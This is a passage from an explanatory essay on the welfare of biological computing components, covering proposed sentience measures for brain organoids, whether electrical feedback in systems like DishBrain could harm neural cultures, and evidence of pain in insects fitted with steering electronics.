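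The team then altered Nav1.7, a channel that sensory neurons use to fire. Some inherited variants of it make people painfully oversensitive, and others leave them unable to feel pain. With a variant that causes oversensitivity, the assembloid produced waves more often. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the other organoids no longer responded in sync. If researchers want to monitor such tissue for something related to pain, coordination along the whole pathway would therefore be a better measure than the amount of firing in the sensory neurons.

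Pasca says that the assembloids "don't 'feel' any pain", because they lack the brain regions that make pain unpleasant. Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist at Imperial College London, agrees that they can't model the experience of pain. She told Sitaraman, in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, that she would like a model that also includes the pathways through which the brain sends signals back to the spinal cord.

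Nociception requires so little that simpler cultures are capable of it. In *Characterization of human iPSC-derived sensory neurons and their functional assessment*, sensory neurons in a dish fired within ten seconds of receiving capsaicin, while cortical neurons did not respond. *Decoding Pain* lists cultures that fired more when researchers exposed them to capsaicin, heat or the venom of a velvet ant. Lidocaine and an opioid silenced the firing in one of them. This change in firing is not evidence of pain, because the drugs act directly on sensory neurons that have no brain attached. By contrast, if a limping animal walks normally after a painkiller, that is some evidence that its leg hurt.

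Pasca's reason for denying pain is a good one, but it applies only to unpleasantness and leaves open whether the assembloid could have a bare sensation. The tissue has connections between thalamus and cortex, which some researchers think a fetus needs for conscious pain, so the case against bare sensation has to rest on other missing parts, such as a brainstem. The assembloid also complicates Browning and Veit's reassurance about nociceptors, because it includes the sensory neurons that ordinary brain tissue lacks. Adding the regions that Pasca and Bannister mention would make it a better model of pain disorders, but would also weaken the reasons for thinking it feels nothing.

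### Activity in reward circuits

Browning and Veit suggest finding out what an organoid likes by keeping it on different surfaces or handling it in different ways, while recording activity in its reward pathways or sampling its chemical signals. If the pathways that accompany pleasure in people were more active under one condition, that would suggest the organoid preferred it. This is the most direct of their proposals, because it could show how the tissue was faring at a particular moment and whether a change had helped.

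The main weakness of this method is that researchers learned what these circuits do by studying whole brains. Dopamine circuits help to control movement as well as reward, and a burst of activity in an isolated circuit may have neither function. In the Stanford assembloid, for example, signals reach a piece of cortex that takes part in human pain, yet the people who built it don't think it feels pain. The method also can't be used on tissue that lacks the relevant circuits. FinalSpark's organoids resemble the forebrain, and with only eight electrodes under each, it would be hard to pick out a reward pathway even if one had formed.

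### Telomere shortening

Browning and Veit also want a measure of how an organoid has fared over its whole life. One candidate is the length of its telomeres, the stretches of repeated DNA that protect the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres get shorter each time a cell divides, and Bateson argues that bad experiences speed up the loss. She writes the idea as an equation:

L₂ = L₁ − r(t₂ − t₁) − m(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)

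L₁ and L₂ are the lengths at two ages, t₁ and t₂, and r is the normal loss per year. Each stressful event adds a loss equal to its strength, a, times its duration, d. The multiplier m runs from 0, for an individual unaffected by stress, to 1, for one with no protection. In human white blood cells, r is about 30 base pairs, or "letters" of DNA, per year. One study followed 263 women for a year and found that each major stressor, such as a divorce, was associated with a further loss of 35 base pairs. A woman with one such stressor and no protection would therefore lose about 65 base pairs instead of 30. The women with the healthiest habits had no additional loss from stressors.

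Experiments on animals support a causal link between stress and telomere shortening. Telomeres shortened faster in mice that spent five months in crowded cages, and in mice that went through repeated cycles of forced swimming, foot shocks, restraint and lost sleep. *Linking telomere dynamics to evolution, life history and environmental change* cites a meta-analysis that found that stress had a harmful effect on telomeres across many vertebrates.

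Recent results are less clear. Campbell, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Telomere length as a biomarker for cumulative experience in broiler chickens*, compared bare pens with pens that had perches, dust baths and toys, and crowded pens with roomier ones. Kidney telomeres were slightly longer in the enriched pens, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Crowding made no difference to kidney telomeres, and neither condition affected telomeres in the gonads. Iannuzzi, Pistucci and colleagues (2026), in *Telomere Dynamics and Cortisol Response in Grazing Goats*, found that telomere measurements in milk from 20 goats fell by about a quarter during bad weather and had mostly recovered 15 days later. A measure that recovers so quickly is a poor record of lifetime experience. Results in people are mixed, and *Telomere Dynamics in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes some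 chronically stressed groups with longer telomeres.

Neurons rarely divide, so Browning and Veit propose measuring telomeres in glia, the brain's support cells. *The Role of Glia Telomere Dysfunction* (Papageorgakopoulou, Bania and colleagues, 2024) reports that telomeres shorten with age in glia but not in neurons. However, *Cell cycle-dependent and -independent telomere shortening accompanies murine brain aging* found that telomeres in the neurons of ageing mice shortened by 39%. Microglia divide more than other glia, but organoids usually lack them.

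A more serious problem with using this measure on organoids is that much of the effect of stress on telomeres depends on parts of the body that organoids lack. In an animal, the adrenal glands release cortisol, which slows telomere repair, and inflammation makes white blood cells divide faster. An organoid has neither adrenal glands nor circulating white blood cells, so it could in principle suffer for months without any effect on its telomeres. The remaining route is oxidative stress (damage from reactive molecules), which poor culture conditions can cause whether or not the organoid is sentient. The mix of cells in an organoid also changes as it grows, and Bateson warns that such a change can look like a change in telomere length.

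### The size of the hippocampus

The hippocampus helps with memory and regulating emotion, and in many mammals it continues to produce new neurons after birth. In *Validation of hippocampal biomarkers of cumulative affective experience* (2019), Poirier, Bateson and colleagues argue that its size and production of neurons reflect an animal's good and bad experiences over time. The human hippocampus tends to be smaller in people with major depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and grows when depressed patients receive treatment. In rodents, restraint and social isolation reduce its volume or its output of neurons, while running wheels and enriched cages increase them. When one experiment exposed mice to identical stressful events, those that behaved as if they were more stressed produced fewer new neurons. This suggests that the hippocampus reflects how an individual responds to an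 event, rather than the event itself.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for telomeres, because the measure rises after good experiences as consistently as it falls after bad ones. But Poirier and colleagues use "affective" to mean measurable physical and behavioural responses, so even in animals the link to conscious feeling is an assumption. They also accept that nobody knows which absolute size indicates a good life, so researchers can only compare groups, or the same animal at different times.

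Learning also changes the hippocampus, so a change there need not reflect welfare. In an animal, Poirier and colleagues would address this by measuring the part of the hippocampus most involved in emotion and checking for changes in stress hormones. An organoid has no stress hormones of its own, and nobody has shown that the parts of a miniature hippocampus would have the same roles. The problem would be worst in a biocomputer, whose makers want the tissue to learn. Browning and Veit acknowledge that today's organoids lack a proper hippocampus. If laboratories grow one, its size will depend heavily on its oxygen supply, and it will produce new neurons simply because it is developing.

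### What cell health can and can't show

Laboratories already measure whether their tissue is in good condition. In *Towards a quality control framework for cerebral cortical organoids*, Castiglione, Madrange and colleagues (2025) score 60-day-old organoids on their shape, growth, cell types, internal structure and DNA damage. To test the scoring, they exposed organoids to five concentrations of hydrogen peroxide. Scores dropped as the concentration rose, and organoids exposed to the highest concentration fell apart. The scoring is meant to reject tissue that would give unreliable results.

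The most common threat to cell health is a lack of oxygen. Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids*, explain the problem with Fick's law:

F = D × ΔC / Δx

F is the flow of oxygen, D is how easily oxygen moves through the liquid, ΔC is the difference in concentration between two points, and Δx is the distance between them. Doubling the distance halves the flow, and cells along the way also use up oxygen, so only cells within about 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of the surface get enough. The centre of a FinalSpark organoid is about 0.25 millimetres deep, so it may get just enough oxygen. The centre of each Stanford organoid was more than a millimetre deep before the organoids fused.

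Cells that run short of oxygen switch on a recognisable set of genes, and many later die, leaving the tissue with a dead core. *Gruffi* found clusters of stressed cells in every organoid dataset it analysed, with signs of low oxygen and trouble in the cells' protein-making machinery. Laboratories can reduce the damage by keeping the medium moving or cutting organoids into thin slices.

These findings are easy to misread because "stress" can mean either that a cell has switched on a chemical defence or that an animal feels threatened or overwhelmed. Balls of liver cells also run short of oxygen at the centre, but nobody concludes that they suffer. Even in sentient tissue, the stressed cells might play no part in its experience.

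Good cell health doesn't guarantee good welfare, since pain depends on working neurons. *From Brain Organoids to Networking Assembloids* reports that cell stress falls when researchers transplant organoids into a mouse's cortex. The cells are healthier, but they may have become part of a brain that can suffer. Better oxygen supply also helps neurons mature, which could bring tissue closer to sentience. Cell-health measures are still useful in a welfare study because they can show when apparent distress is only a sign of poor oxygen supply.

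### A worked experiment

Browning and Veit recommend measuring tissue before and after placing it in different conditions. Suppose a laboratory has 20 assembloids with dopamine circuits and glia, and that they are plausible candidates for sentience. The laboratory takes baseline measurements and a small sample of cells from each. Ten then spend 60 days in still medium, and the other ten in medium that a pump keeps moving. All the numbers below are invented.

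| Measure (invented averages) | Baseline, all 20 | Still medium, day 60 | Moving medium, day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts from dopamine neurons, per minute | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Glial telomere length, relative to baseline | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Cells with active low-oxygen genes | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Dead cells | 10% | 25% | 12% |

On Browning and Veit's measures, the assembloids fared better in moving medium than in still medium. Bursts rose by 2.0 per minute in moving medium and fell by 1.0 in still medium. Telomeres lost 4% of their length in moving medium, compared with 10% in still medium.

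Cell health could explain much of this. In real experiments, *Protocol for generating human assembloids to investigate thalamocortical and corticothalamic synaptic transmission* reports that organoids grown without agitation are smaller and have proportionally larger dead cores. The laboratory can check whether cell survival accounts for the difference in bursts by dividing each burst figure by the fraction of cells alive. In still medium, where 75% of the cells are alive, 3.0 divided by 0.75 is 4.0. In moving medium, where 88% are alive, 6.0 divided by 0.88 is about 6.8. Survival explains only part of the gap.

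The surviving neurons may also have matured further with more oxygen, and mature neurons may fire more. The laboratory could test this by swapping the two groups' conditions. The bursts should change slowly after the swap if the difference came from maturity. A change within minutes would mean the circuit was responding to its current conditions, though that response could still be purely chemical. A third group, kept in still medium with extra oxygen, would help separate the effect of oxygen from the effect of the medium's movement.

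As a control for the telomere result, the laboratory could keep liver organoids under the same conditions for 60 days. If their telomeres shortened by a similar amount, feelings would not be needed to explain the shortening in the neural tissue.

Even if the difference in bursts remained after all these checks, the laboratory would not know whether more bursts meant that the tissue was faring better. A researcher could ask a person how they felt, or see whether a rat returned to the place where its dopamine neurons had been most active. With tissue, a crude substitute would be a closed loop in which one pattern of spikes switched on the pump. If that pattern became more common than in a control group whose pump ran equally often but at random times, the tissue would have learned to produce activity that kept the medium moving. But fresh oxygen might strengthen whichever connections had just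 been active, which would make the pattern more common without the tissue liking anything.

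## Does training neurons with electrical feedback harm them?

Electrical training probably does no harm that matters to the neural cultures in use today. The pulses seem to leave the cells healthy. The main argument that training could hurt them depends on a failed prediction feeling bad, which is doubtful for tissue without a body. The question is still worth asking because engineers train this tissue partly with signals that it comes to avoid, and an animal that learns to avoid something usually dislikes it.

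### How DishBrain played *Pong*

Most of the debate concerns DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They grew flat cultures of up to about a million cells on chips with some 26,000 electrodes. Some of the neurons came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. The researchers connected the cultures to a game with one paddle and a ball that bounced off the walls. Eight electrodes delivered all the stimulation. The software recorded from up to 1,024 electrodes and assigned some of them to two "motor regions".

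1. The software stimulated one of the eight electrodes, depending on where the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulse rate showed how close the ball was, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle. Each pulse was 75 millivolts.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software compared the firing in the two motor regions. More firing in the first moved the paddle up, and more in the second moved it down. The software adjusted for cultures that were naturally busier on one side.
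3. If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 75 millivolts, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second. The game then continued.
4. If the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered 150-millivolt pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at a rate of 5 a second. After four seconds of rest, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The culture received only electrical pulses. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, calls *Pong* a metaphor because the team could have displayed the same pulses and spikes in hundreds of other ways.

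The pulses don't seem to have injured the cells. In pilot tests, cultures survived an hour of stimulation at up to 3,000 millivolts, 20 times the strength of the miss signal, with no significant change in their spontaneous activity. They did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, probably because the wells warmed up and lost water. If the tissue were sentient, though, a pulse that did no damage could still feel bad.

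### How much the cultures improved

The main experiment covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. The team compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes with the average in the last fifteen. The three main controls were chips with liquid but no cells, a simulated game in which random noise moved the paddle, and cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any stimulation. Only the cultures that received the ball's position and the feedback improved. In the last fifteen minutes, both the human and the mouse cultures beat every control.

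The improvement is statistically clear, with a t value of 10.4 for the human cultures and 6.2 for the mouse cultures. But a t value measures how far a difference stands out from random variation, so it can be high even when the difference is small. The level of play was modest, since the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The human cultures also began worse than the chips without cells, which left them more room to improve. The cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each session.

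A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the feedback itself. Some cultures received the usual signals. For others, the team replaced the noise after a miss with silence and removed the hit signal. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced on after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved significantly over a session, although those with silence ended up doing better than those with no feedback. Signals about the ball's position did not help a culture unless its activity had consequences.

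### Why neurons might avoid noise

Kagan and colleagues chose these signals because of the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who is also an author of the DishBrain paper. It holds that any self-organising system acts to keep its surprise low. Surprise has a technical meaning here:

surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the system's internal model gave to an input before it arrived. If the next pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, p is 1/8 and the surprise is 3 bits. If the model was certain where the pulse would come from, the surprise is 0. Free energy is a related quantity that is never smaller than surprise, so a system that reduces it also limits how surprised it can be.

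A system can reduce its prediction errors by improving its model or by acting to make its inputs more predictable. No model can predict random noise, so a culture can avoid it only by acting to prevent it, which in DishBrain means hitting the ball. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Brett Kagan compares the noise to a world in which a can of drink sometimes turns into a chicken or a firework when someone reaches for it.

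The results fit this theory, but Kagan and colleagues say they are not conclusive. The miss signal was twice as strong as the hit signal and lasted 40 times as long, so the two differed in more than predictability. The team also estimated the cultures' surprise from how disordered their firing was. Disorder rose after the miss signal, as the theory predicted, but it was even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less.

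The paper also mentions a simpler explanation, that fast, regular pulses may strengthen the connections a culture has just used, while random pulses disrupt them. Firing patterns that came before a hit would then tend to survive, and those that came before a miss would tend to break up. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) similarly explains closed-loop training in general through ordinary rules for how connections between neurons change.

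If this is right, the culture "avoids" noise only in the sense that its activity changes until the noise stops. Similarly, if someone shakes a tray of marbles until they have all fallen into holes, none of the marbles has tried to avoid the shaking. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones took a similar view when the paper came out, telling the Science Media Centre (2022) that these were "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

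Avoidance need not involve feeling even if the free energy principle is correct. The principle is meant to apply to self-organising systems at every scale, including single cells, and few people think that a single cell dislikes surprises. Kagan told Scientific American that asking whether the neurons like the game is like asking whether a computer likes the reward function of a learning program. This comparison is a weaker argument than the one about single cells, because brains are also made of neurons and do like things. It assumes that a culture is more like a computer than a brain, which is the point in dispute.

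### The dispute over the word "sentience"

The DishBrain paper used "sentience" in the broad sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions". Thirty researchers objected in the same journal. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists and challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

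In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, the DishBrain team (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) reply that they meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". In work on the free energy principle, they explain, familiar words have technical meanings, so a "belief" is just a probability distribution. They deny seeking media buzz and suggest that future papers include glossaries, but they accept that their introduction left out some earlier research. Training neurons in a loop was not new. In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) mentions robots controlled by cultured rat neurons from around 1999 and a 2004 experiment in which 25,000 rat neurons flew a simulated fighter jet.

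The reply explains what the team meant by "sentience". By their definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that learned the layout of a room might be sentient too. But it was a poor word to put in a title, because many readers take it to mean the ability to feel. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word because it is easily confused, and cites the team's usage as an example. Cortical Labs also used grand language in its publicity, calling its creation "An entirely new mode of being" in a 2021 post quoted in *Playing Brains*.

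### The argument that such a system could suffer

*Playing Brains*, by Stephen Milford, David Shaw and Georg Starke, examines what would follow if the theory behind DishBrain were true. Its argument doesn't rely on the word "sentience".

1. The DishBrain team explains the cultures' learning by the free energy principle.
2. Mark Solms, who has worked with Friston to extend the principle to consciousness, holds that increasing uncertainty "is felt as unpleasure" and decreasing uncertainty as pleasure.
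3. The signal after a miss increases uncertainty on purpose.
4. So if a system like DishBrain became complex enough to be conscious, its misses would feel bad.

Milford, Shaw and Starke doubt that DishBrain is conscious, because it has so few neurons. They find no clear evidence that it suffers, but think a more advanced version might. They want strict limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses and the length of experiments until there is more agreement about consciousness, but they do not call for a moratorium on all such research.

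The first premise is true, but the team can think that neurons reduce free energy without accepting Solms's account of feeling, which the argument also needs. *Playing Brains* grants that the free energy principle did not begin as a theory of consciousness, and that even Solms and Friston think some prediction is unconscious. The argument is harder for Friston to reject, because he co-wrote both the DishBrain paper and the theory of feeling.

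The argument is weakest at its second premise, which treats a failure to predict an electrical pulse as a failure to meet the body's needs. *Playing Brains* quotes Solms on "deviation away from a homeostatic settling point". Body temperature has a settling point of this kind, and an animal that drifts too far from it dies. Missing the ball in *Pong* had no effect on the culture's food or warmth. Milford, Shaw and Starke treat the electrical feedback as information about the culture's internal state, but it came from outside, through the same eight electrodes that were used to signal the ball's position.

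Neurons regulate their own firing rates, and strong random pulses could disturb this balance. That alone would not show that the neurons feel anything bad, because all living cells keep some things in balance. If any such disturbance felt bad, a liver cell would also feel bad when it was short of salt.

Prediction error and bad feeling also occur separately in ordinary life. People enjoy some surprises, and an injection can hurt even when the patient knows exactly when it is coming. Research in animals by Kay Tye and others links valence to particular circuits, the best studied of which run through the amygdala. DishBrain was a single layer of cortical neurons with no such structure, which is another reason for doubt. Disorder in the cultures' firing is also a doubtful measure of displeasure, because by that measure silence would have been worse for them than the noise.

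*Playing Brains* also checks DishBrain against four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering.

| Metzinger's condition | How *Playing Brains* applies it | How well this works |
|---|---|---|
| The system is conscious | Possible in a more complex version | Depends on Solms's theory |
| It has a model of itself, so that a feeling is its own | Worth considering, because self-models help organisms adapt and DishBrain adapts | Poorly, since a system can adapt without a self-model |
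| It has preferences, and thwarting them feels bad | Prediction errors feel bad | Depends on the second premise |
| It can't distance itself from the feeling | Likely, because that ability takes extra processing and seems to have evolved rarely | Well, but this matters only if there is a feeling |

The argument therefore doesn't show that DishBrain or a larger flat culture would suffer. It is also weak evidence that present cultures don't suffer, because the number of neurons is a poor guide to sentience. The argument would be stronger for an assembloid with circuits for valence, especially if its supply of oxygen or food depended on its success in a task, because failure could then deprive the tissue of something it needed.

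### The feedback in later systems

Later experiments use similar signals under different names. Zhou and colleagues, whose cultures steered an agent through a grid, call their feedback "reinforcing" or "plasticity inducing". In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), cultures receive "reward and punishment" depending on whether software correctly identifies an image from their spikes.

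| System | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DishBrain | A short, regular burst | Four seconds of random pulses |
| Grid world | Pulses meant to reinforce the response | Pulses meant to encourage a different response |
| *DOOM* | A regular burst | Faster bursts, or random pulses after damage |
| FinalSpark's organoid | Light that releases dopamine | No dopamine |

The *DOOM* demonstration of early 2026 reused DishBrain's miss signal. About 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 helped control a character that wandered through corridors, fired at enemies and often died. *Feedback system*, in the DOOM Neuron documentation, lists the settings. When the character took damage, the culture received irregular pulses at 5 a second for four seconds, followed by four seconds of rest. The general punishment signal had three times as many pulses as the general reward signal, at three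 times the rate.

The software also made feedback stronger when an event was unexpected. It used a standard quantity from machine learning, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward the program has received, V is the future reward it predicted before the event, V′ is its prediction afterwards, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In the documentation's example, a kill that the program partly predicted (δ = 0.5) triggers 44 pulses at 22 per second, while a very unexpected one (δ = 8) triggers 100 pulses at 50 per second.

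The conventional program, which runs on an ordinary computer, makes the prediction in this formula. Even if prediction errors feel bad, that is no reason to think the program's errors feel bad to the culture. In this respect, the argument in *Playing Brains* fits *DOOM* less well than *Pong*, although the random pulses after damage are unpredictable in both games.

The documentation describes those pulses as "uncomfortable stimulation" and compares them to pain. The text appears to be machine-written, so it is weak evidence of what the makers believe, and nobody measured discomfort.

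It is also unclear how much of the learning took place in the neurons. In *doom-neuron*, the project's code and notes, Sean Cole argues that the living cells were learning. When he replaced their spikes with random ones or with silence, learning stopped. Scores also kept rising after he froze the part of the software that chose the pulses. Buntz then ran the code 601 times without any living cells. In the 451 runs on the faster machine, the character passed a set score in 27% of games when the software received its normal simulated signal, 7% when it received noise and 8% when it received nothing. These runs show that the software needs a structured signal, but they can't show that neurons learn. If the software did most of the learning, a character that got better at avoiding damage would be no evidence that the culture had learned to avoid anything.

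### Dopamine as a training signal

Dopamine helps animals learn from bad experiences, so FinalSpark's use of it is not necessarily kinder than noise, even though popular accounts treat dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. Northwestern University's *How dopamine helps us learn to avoid bad outcomes* (2025) reports that dopamine signals in two brain areas respond differently to negative events, and that the response depends on whether the situation is predictable or controllable.

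Dopamine's effect also depends on where it acts. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes an experiment in which researchers paired an odour with artificial stimulation of dopamine fibres in one part of the striatum of mice. Neurons there gradually responded more strongly to the odour. The dopamine acted as a teaching signal in a circuit suited to using it. FinalSpark released dopamine into the liquid around a forebrain-like organoid, where it could have changed the cells' firing without reaching a similar circuit. If the dopamine did increase the number of spikes, that would show that it affected the tissue, but not whether the tissue felt pleasure.

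### Would rewards be kinder than punishments?

Replacing punishing signals with rewarding ones would remove the worry only if engineers knew which signals the tissue found pleasant. The change makes no difference to tissue that has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. If the tissue does have them, the labels could be backwards, and the "rewarding" signal of 100 pulses a second through every electrode might feel worse than the "punishing" scattered noise.

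Training with rewards alone doesn't get rid of disappointment either. If a system has come to expect a reward worth 1 and receives nothing, with no further reward to come, the temporal-difference error is 0 − 1 = −1. If prediction errors feel bad, as *Playing Brains* assumes, a missing reward could feel bad too. Under the same assumption, falling uncertainty would feel good, so a culture that learned quickly might enjoy its training overall, and one that never improved would be worst off. *Playing Brains* mentions this positive side but doesn't pursue it.

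Changing the signals would make more sense if researchers had found working circuits for valence in the tissue. If random pulses triggered the circuits that are active when people are distressed, and a milder signal did not, researchers would have a reason to use the milder signal even if it slowed learning. Nobody has such evidence for preferring one signal to another in a flat culture like DishBrain.

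## What changes when the component comes from an animal or is one?

The evidence of sentience gets stronger as more of the animal remains. A dish of mouse neurons has no more behaviour to observe than a dish of human ones, but a cockroach with electrodes in its antennae can learn to avoid a place where it was shocked, and it can try to pull the electrodes out. Supplying animal components also usually requires breeding and killing an animal, a harm that human cell lines mostly avoid.

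### From loose neurons to whole insects

Of the components that come from animals, separated neurons keep the least of the animal's original brain structure. To make DishBrain's mouse cultures, which got better at *Pong* just as the human ones did, researchers broke up the cortex of mouse embryos into single cells, which then formed new connections on the chip. None of the mouse's own circuits survive this process, so the reasons for doubting that a flat human culture feels anything apply equally to a mouse culture.

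A brain slice keeps its local wiring. The ferret slices that Barbero-Castillo and colleagues used to study inhibition still had the layers of the visual cortex. These slices were not part of a computer, but in 2000, researchers at Northwestern University connected a larger piece of brain to a small wheeled robot to study how neural tissue adapts. They used the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, and kept it alive in salt solution. Signals from the robot's light sensors stimulated the brainstem, and its firing drove the wheels. Different brainstems responded to light in different but consistent ways, and the responses changed when the team altered the input.

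This case is closer to the edge of sentience than any cortical organoid. Birch imagines researchers joining an organoid to a living mouse brainstem, and thinks that, to be consistent, we should treat the result as a sentience candidate. The robot experiment used a real lamprey brainstem, but Birch's rule also requires sleep-wake cycles, which the experiment wasn't designed to detect.

An isolated sense organ can work very well without a brain. In 2020, engineers at the University of Washington mounted an antenna from a hawkmoth on a small drone, because moth antennae detect smells better than artificial sensors of that size. Wires in the antenna picked up its response to an odour, and the drone used the signal to search for the source. The antenna kept working for up to four hours. Birch doesn't count organs other than the brain as sentience candidates, so any welfare concern here is about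 the moth that lost its antenna.

In the most extreme case, the component is a whole animal. *Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains* (Kai, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes Madagascar hissing cockroaches with a controller and battery implanted in their abdomens. The researchers hope such insects will one day search collapsed buildings. Pulses to an antenna turn the insect, and pulses to the cerci, two sensory appendages at its rear, make it walk. The cockroaches reached a target in 60 of 66 trials. They got under a low barrier in 90% of attempts, almost as often as untouched cockroaches, compared with only about 15% when the same electronics were mounted on their backs.

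### What a whole animal can show

Insects have nociceptors, so pulling away from heat could be a reflex, and researchers look for behaviour that a reflex can't easily explain. In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) assessed six orders of insects against eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. Two orders, one containing flies and mosquitoes and the other cockroaches and termites, each met six. According to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, that is more than some animals that British law already recognises as sentient have met.

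Trade-offs are among the most informative tests. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders at a harmful 55 °C, marked by different colours. When the unheated feeders contained plenty of sugar, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the team reduced the sugar in the unheated feeders, the bees fed from the hot ones more often. The bees relied on colours they had learned, so their brains must have been weighing heat against food. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* suggests that such weighing requires a common scale of value, which pleasure and pain plausibly provide in people.

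Wound-tending tests whether an animal treats an injury as being in a particular place. In 2017, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* found no report of bees persistently grooming an injured body part. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* later reported the results of touching bumblebees on one antenna with a 65 °C probe. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did.

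Learning is the test most relevant to biocomputers, because engineers say neural cultures also learn to avoid things. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* describes cockroaches that learned to avoid places where they had received electric shocks, and fruit flies that avoided an odour a day after a single session of shocks. This is better evidence than anything DishBrain did, because a cockroach controls its own body, and its brain evolved to keep that body out of danger.

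Preference tests have given less support to the idea that insects feel pain. Injured honeybees did not drink more morphine than uninjured ones, as they might have if it relieved their pain. But this is weak evidence against pain in bees, because insects lack the receptors that morphine acts on in vertebrates. The bees also had access to the drugged and plain feeders at the same time, so they might not have linked the relief to the right one. Reports of insects ignoring serious injuries are a better reason for doubt, although some are only anecdotes.

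The recent evidence mostly points towards pain in insects. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* traces how signals of harm produce immediate escape and lasting avoidance in fruit flies. In November 2026, *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* extended work on lasting sensitivity from flies to ants. (Allodynia is a pain-like response to something normally harmless, and hyperalgesia is an exaggerated response to something harmful.) None of these results proves that insects feel pain, since a machine could also trade off heat against sugar or protect a damaged part. But evidence from several independent kinds of test makes the cockroach a sentience candidate, and nobody could run most of those tests on a slice or culture of neural tissue.

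### What the electronics do to the insect

Few studies of insects with electronics follow what happens to the animal. Drinkwater (2026), in *INSTAR*, examined 150 recent papers on invertebrates of all kinds. Only 32% reported any indicator of how the animals might be feeling, and only 10% humane endpoints, the points at which researchers would stop an experiment to spare an animal further harm.

Kai and colleagues did track survival. Four of the first seven cockroaches died within a week of surgery, although the species can live for more than two years. *Streamlined shape of cyborg cockroach promotes traversability in confined environments* (2024), an earlier version of the study, suggests a possible cause. After the operation, the team could no longer see a heartbeat in three of the insects, and all three soon died. For the next seven cockroaches, the surgeons gently separated the tissue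 from the outer shell before pushing the electronics in. Six of these cockroaches lived more than 50 days. That is a large improvement, although the groups were too small for the difference in first-week survival to be statistically significant.

The survivors also walked normally, which shows that the implant didn't hamper their legs, but an animal in pain can sometimes walk normally too. The paper judges survival mainly by what a mission needs. It calls three days sufficient, partly because this fits the "practical replacement cycle of cyborg units", so a cockroach that died on the fourth day would meet the standard.

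*Paraborg* (Le, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest description of insects resisting stimulation. The team fitted five giant burrowing cockroaches with a spring-loaded syringe, meant to deliver drugs to people trapped under rubble, and steered them with pulses to the antennae and cerci. The syringe injected a silicone target in 18 of 25 trials. While choosing the stimulation settings, the team found that pulses lasting 3 to 5 milliseconds made the insects turn sharply and try to remove the electrodes. Longer bouts of stimulation made them turn back slightly or stop moving, which the team thought might indicate tissue damage.

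The team therefore chose gentler settings. But when an insect stopped responding during a trial, the operator raised the pulse frequency by 10 pulses per second. For an engineer, this restores control. A fading response might mean that the insect has become used to the pulses, that its tissue is damaged, or that it is exhausted. If the insect can suffer, stronger stimulation is reasonable only in the first case.

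After the trials, the researchers removed the electrodes and returned the cockroaches to their colony. Defector's *You're Trapped Under Rubble And These Guys Are Your EMTs. WYD?* reports that four of the five were still alive about a year later and had produced two generations of offspring. The fifth died after three months, but had seemed to be declining before the experiment. Five insects are too few to rule out lasting harm, and their long survival is little evidence of how the trials felt. The same caution applies to the claim in Nanyang Technological University's *AI-powered robot assembles search and rescue cyborg insects* that staff can remove the backpacks "without any adverse effects".

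One team has tried to take the insect's condition into account while steering it. The University of Osaka's *AI listens to insect body signals to guide cyborg cockroaches* (2026) describes a backpack that recorded a cockroach's heartbeat, neural signals and movement. Software trained on these signals identified, with 93% accuracy, whether the cockroach was near food, heat, a chemical or ultraviolet light, or in its normal surroundings. When the signals suggested that the insect was trying to escape something, the system stopped stimulating it and let it respond in its own way.

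This improves on steering an insect without regard to its state, but the software identifies only surroundings, and any feelings must be inferred from them. The system also uses ultraviolet light to make the insect turn, and the cockroaches' responses to that light resembled their responses to heat and chemicals. In the test maze, unsteered cockroaches tended to stay in the chambers with food. The electronics made some of them leave, overriding a preference the animals had plainly shown.

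### Animals that die before the experiment

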